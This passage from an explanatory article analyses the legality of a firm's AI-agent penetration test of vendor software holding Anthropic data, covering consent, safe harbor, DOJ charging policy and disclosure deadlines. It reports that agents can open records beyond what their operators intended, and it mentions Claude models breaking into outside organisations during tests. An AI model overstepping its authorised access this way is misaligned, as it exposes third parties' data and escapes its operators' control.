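| Looking for flaws in the vendor's product | The vendor |
| Using a flaw to enter Anthropic's account there | The vendor, and Anthropic for its own account |
| Reading data once inside | Mainly Anthropic, but other people and companies also have rights over some of the data |

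Looking for flaws is the simplest step to judge. If the vendor ran a bug bounty that covered the product, Cathedral may have had permission under that programme. If the vendor didn't, Anthropic's rules couldn't give that permission. Cathedral may not have needed it if it could install a copy of the product on its own computers, as the researchers who hacked OpenAI did with Discourse, although a software licence can forbid such testing. That option isn't available for a product that only the vendor hosts, because every attempt runs on the vendor's machines.

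Anthropic's consent helps with the second step, but it may not be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court ruled on a company that had logged in to Facebook accounts with the users' consent. The court found that this consent had arguably given Power Ventures permission at first, but that the company broke the federal anti-hacking law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. By the same reasoning, a vendor could probably have overridden Anthropic's consent by objecting to Cathedral's test. No outlet reports that any vendor objected.

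It is also unclear whether Anthropic consented to this step. Both sets of rules forbid attacks that compromise the security or confidentiality of "any account that is not your own". Anthropic may have written this mainly to protect Claude users, but its literal wording also covers Anthropic's account with a vendor. Vendors often set a similar limit in their own bug bounties and ask researchers to prove a flaw using their own test accounts. Cathedral could therefore have had permission to look for the flaw but not to use it against Anthropic.

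Once the agents were inside, Anthropic's limits on reading data applied to its own records, and it couldn't give permission to read other customers' data. If the flaw bypassed the vendor's separation between customers, the agents could have opened another company's records by mistake, without that company's consent. If the agents used a token to move from the vendor's product into a system that Anthropic runs itself, Anthropic could authorise what they did there, as long as they followed its rules.

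### What safe harbor covers

Safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow a programme's rules. Anthropic makes this promise to people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to comply with its policy. Its accusation could have legal consequences, because Anthropic could decide that Cathedral had lost this protection. No outlet reports that Anthropic has threatened to sue.

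HackerOne recommends against letting a company alone judge good faith. It says the two sides should try to agree, and turn to best practices and standards if they can't. Cathedral's appeal to best practice would carry more weight under that approach. Anthropic's old disclosure programme included HackerOne's standard text for companies, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, but HackerOne's record of the bug bounty rules from May doesn't show it. HackerOne turns it on by default for new programmes, so the record may be incomplete.

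A promise of this kind can also help the company that makes it. HackerOne points out that some privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised access, so a clear authorisation may help show that a test wasn't a reportable data breach. Anthropic would weaken that argument by claiming that Cathedral went beyond what the company had authorised.

Anthropic's promise doesn't bind the vendors. They could sue Cathedral under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which also makes unauthorised access a crime. For the criminal part, a 2022 policy of the Department of Justice offers some protection. It directs federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines with three conditions:

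- The researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- The researcher designs the work to avoid harm to individuals and the public.
- The researcher uses the results primarily to make that class of products, or the people who use them, safer.

The definition doesn't mention the owner's permission, so it could cover Cathedral's work on the vendors' products even if the vendors never agreed to it. Cathedral's notice to the vendors supports its case on the third condition. Its hope of winning government contracts counts against it a little, but many researchers earn money from their findings, and the department's example of bad faith is extortion. This administration also seems unlikely to prosecute a company that several of its agencies have hired.

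The policy still appears to be in force. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), it is in the Justice Manual, the Justice Department's handbook for prosecutors. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) treats it as current. The department has moved its 2022 announcement of the policy to an archive site, with a warning that the information may be outdated, but this doesn't repeal the policy.

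The policy protects researchers less than a law would, because the department can change it and it only restrains federal prosecutors. States can still prosecute under their own anti-hacking laws. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy has no effect on civil claims, so a vendor could still sue.

HackerOne's newer safe harbor for AI research probably doesn't help Cathedral either. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers who test AI systems, for example by trying to get past a model's safety training, and, according to CyberScoop, to support them if third parties bring claims over authorised work. Cathedral used AI systems to test ordinary business software, which the safe harbor doesn't cover. Adopting it also doesn't change which systems a programme covers.

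### What if the agents went further than Cathedral intended?

Anthropic's bug bounty rules mention AI mainly as a source of bad reports. Anthropic may reject false or theoretical findings that AI wrote, and it requires researchers to validate each flaw and show that it works. The rules don't forbid using agents, but they warn against tools that generate substantial traffic.

But the rules assume that a researcher decides what to open, and an agent may open something its operator never intended it to. Anthropic has had this problem itself, when Claude models broke into outside organisations during its tests. No outlet reports that Cathedral's agents exceeded their instructions.

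Anthropic's rules don't settle whether the exception for inadvertent access covers records that an agent opens on purpose but its operator didn't mean to access. Suppose an operator tells an agent to prove that it can get into an HR system, and the agent opens 500 salary records to make sure. Anthropic could reasonably say that the operator should have set a limit beforehand, but a court might disagree.

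The Justice Department's policy has a similar gap. As Crowell & Moring describe it, prosecutors should look for evidence that the conduct was good-faith research and that the defendant intended it to be. The two usually go together when a person does the testing, but an agent can go well beyond what its operator intended in good faith. The department also says it focuses on people who knew that part of a system was off limits and entered it anyway, but an operator may not know where an agent went until they read its logs. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, and the department had not issued further guidance on it. She was talking about research on AI systems, so the use of agents as testers is probably even less settled.

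Agents also make it harder to report everything. They can take thousands of actions in 12 hours, and a person summarising the results may miss that one of those actions opened a file. Cathedral could have left something out without meaning to hide it. It could avoid this by giving Anthropic the agents' complete logs, with sensitive data removed. It is not publicly known whether Cathedral offered its logs.

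The test may have conflicted with the ban on keeping data even if Cathedral saved no files itself. When an agent reads a message, the text goes into the model. If another company hosts that model, the text goes to that company's servers, which may store it for a while. Cathedral might have sent Anthropic's internal messages to an outside firm this way, but it hasn't said which model it used or where the model ran.

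### Why are the vendors' names still secret?

Cathedral has withheld the vendors' names, which is normal while a flaw is unfixed. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor privately, gives it time to release a fix, and then publishes. Most researchers also set a deadline, so that a vendor can't keep a flaw quiet by never fixing it. For many years, 90 days was a common deadline.

AI is shortening these deadlines. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced new ones for the flaws that it finds in other organisations' software. These deadlines don't govern Cathedral's findings, but they are a good example of current practice. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, compares the old and new periods:

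| Period | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Before publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Before publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Before asking an outside coordinator to help reach a silent vendor | 30 days | 15 days |
| Between a fix and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

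Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day period assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Models now help write fixes, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If Cathedral's agents really needed less than 12 hours, other people's agents could plausibly have found the same flaws soon afterwards.

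Anthropic admitted that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers of that software another 30 days. Under the new policy, vendors that are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for software that is especially hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

Cathedral says it notified the vendors in October. A 90-day deadline would run out between 30 December and late January, so by that standard Cathedral's silence in early December is unremarkable. A 30-day deadline would have run out by late November. Anthropic's policy also allows earlier publication once a fix is out, and the vendors had confirmed their fixes by the end of October. If Cathedral followed the 2027 version of that policy, it could already have named the vendors and published the technical details.

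Cathedral may have agreed to a longer schedule with the vendors, or may be waiting for customers who have to install the fix themselves. The vendors might also never name themselves. A company can often fix a flaw in a product it hosts without announcing it, because its customers have nothing to install.
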